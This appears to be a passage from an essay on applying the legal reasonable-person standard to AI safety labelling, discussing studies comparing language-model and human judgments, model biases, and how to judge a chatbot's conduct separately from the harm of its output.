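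Outsiders can't examine the rulings either, because Cisco has not released the definitions. Berlin and Swanda explain that these contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour and examples that people could misuse. This is a fair reason to withhold some of the examples, but a weaker one for withholding every ruling. Cisco also has a commercial interest in what counts as harmful, since customers switch off a filter that blocks too many legitimate conversations.

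The rules also leave some cases undecided. The three strongest models still had 191 disagreements over the ChatGPT conversations. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample by hand and found that most were ambiguous. Each model had relied on a different real provision, and a person could settle the matter only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. The long definitions made that question arise less often but didn't answer it. Telling the models to be highly or moderately cautious didn't answer it either, because they interpreted the instruction differently. Jurors answer this kind of question by imagining a reasonable person.

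Clearer rules help people too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had AI models and human coders classify texts from 14 political science studies. Clarifying a vague set of instructions raised agreement among the coders and between coders and capable models. Recent models agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, and both had trouble with the same texts.

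Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the human label shouldn't automatically win when a human and a model disagree. That makes sense if both are applying a written rule, but not in descriptive labelling, where the developer wants to know the annotator's own view. The three human coders were also the paper's authors, all doctoral students trained in political science, so a model that agrees with them may not agree with the public.

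### AI models as reasonable people

Some researchers have asked AI models directly what is reasonable, without giving them a long definition. Arbel repeated three published experiments with models in place of people. A model starts each session with no memory of the others, so Arbel could randomly assign versions of a case to sessions, much as researchers assign them to participants.

In about 10,000 simulated judgments, the models reproduced the main human patterns. Their judgments, like those of the participants in Jaeger's study, gave more weight to what other people usually do than to costs and benefits. The models treated a lie about the essential nature of a transaction as undermining consent more than other lies, even when the other lies mattered more to the victim. They also judged hidden fees to be more enforceable than fair. Legal textbooks teach something different on these points,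 so the models were probably not just reproducing the law.

Arbel found that the models were better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. Arbel therefore recommends using them as something like a dictionary, which a judge could consult but wouldn't have to follow. The large number of sessions makes the estimate of how a model answers more precise, but it doesn't bring the model's answers closer to the public's.

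Patel and colleagues asked 500 people and 26 models from six companies about 25 quantities, including Tobia's 13. Roughly half of the people said what amount would be reasonable, and the rest said what amount would be ideal. Each model said what amount would be reasonable 20 times for every question. Most of the models' answers were within the human range, but some typical answers were far apart.

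| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before deportation | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a person waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes a police traffic stop should take | 12 | 15 |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee from joining a competitor | 6 | 12 |

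Patel and colleagues think the models lean towards governments and companies. Alternatively, the models may have been recalling legal rules. American immigration law sets a 90-day period for deporting someone after a final order. Most models answered 24 hours to a question about notice, and several states require landlords to give tenants that much notice before entering. Arbel designed the experiments to keep remembered law out of the answers, whereas short questions about a single number make recall more likely. Under either explanation, a developer who wanted the public's view would get the wrong number.

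The models also agreed with each other too much. Patel and colleagues list the typical spread of answers for 22 of the questions, and the models' answers varied less than people's on 13, equally on four and more on five. A panel of models can therefore look unanimous on a question that divides the public. It also provides less independent information than its size suggests. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, all 26 models together would provide less information than two independent judges.

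Finally, Patel and colleagues compared the models' pattern of answers across all 25 questions with those of different social groups. The models' answers were closer to those of men than women, White people than others, people aged 45 or over than younger people, and people with a degree than those without. This resembles Moran's complaint, but the evidence is weaker than the list suggests. Patel and colleagues call the differences modest and seldom found strong differences on individual questions. Their significance test used thousands of simulated comparisons drawn from the same 500 people, and with enough simulations even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

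Arbel's results are compatible with those of Patel and colleagues. Arbel mainly tested whether changing a detail of a case moved people's and models' judgments in the same direction, while Patel and colleagues tested whether the amounts and the spread were right. A safety label depends on the amount, because each item has to fall on one side of a line, and a developer needs the spread to know whether the label is contested. Models could help identify which details of an answer are worth asking people about, but they are a poor replacement for those people. They have also learned partly from earlier safety preference data, so using them as the reasonable person would count earlier annotators' judgments twice.

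### A chatbot's conduct and a text's harm

Rane wants AI researchers to make the reasonable person standard an explicit goal, and to build and test models with it in mind. One attraction is that courts often judge words by how a reasonable listener would understand them, whatever the speaker privately meant. In a 1907 case, an employee threatened to leave unless the company renewed his contract. The president replied, "go ahead, you're all right", and later denied agreeing to anything. The court held the company to a renewed contract.

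This approach suits chatbots because people can judge what a customer would reasonably conclude from a chatbot's words, even though nobody quite knows what it would mean for a chatbot to intend something. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for false information its chatbot had given a customer.

Rane is persuasive about how to judge a chatbot's conduct, but less so about how to train one. Training towards "reasonable" behaviour requires examples, and somebody has to decide which examples are reasonable. The standard also makes allowances for human weakness that a developer may not want to make for a machine. Few developers would be happy with a chatbot that lied to each user four or five times a week, but in one of Tobia's comparisons, people put the legally reasonable number of lies at 4.5 a week, between an ideal of about three and an average of about 24.

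A reasonable chatbot can also produce harmful text. Berlin and Swanda give the example of a user who innocently asks for a summary of a public forum thread, in which people turn out to be organising abuse against a real person. The summary may contain harmful material even if the chatbot did nothing careless. Conversely, a chatbot that recommends a dose of medicine without asking what else the user takes has been careless, even if the dose turns out to be safe. Berlin and Swanda label harmful intent and harmful content separately, but neither label records whether the chatbot took reasonable care, so that needs a separate question.

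The two judgments also call for different information. People judge conduct more harshly when it ends badly. In an experiment that Tobia and colleagues cite, 24% of mock jurors who learned that a patient had become violent found the therapist negligent, compared with 6% of those who learned that the patient had not. An annotator who reviews a chatbot's conduct after an accident should therefore label it before learning the outcome. An annotator who rates how harmful a text is should see any available evidence about the effects of such texts, because harmfulness depends largely on those effects.
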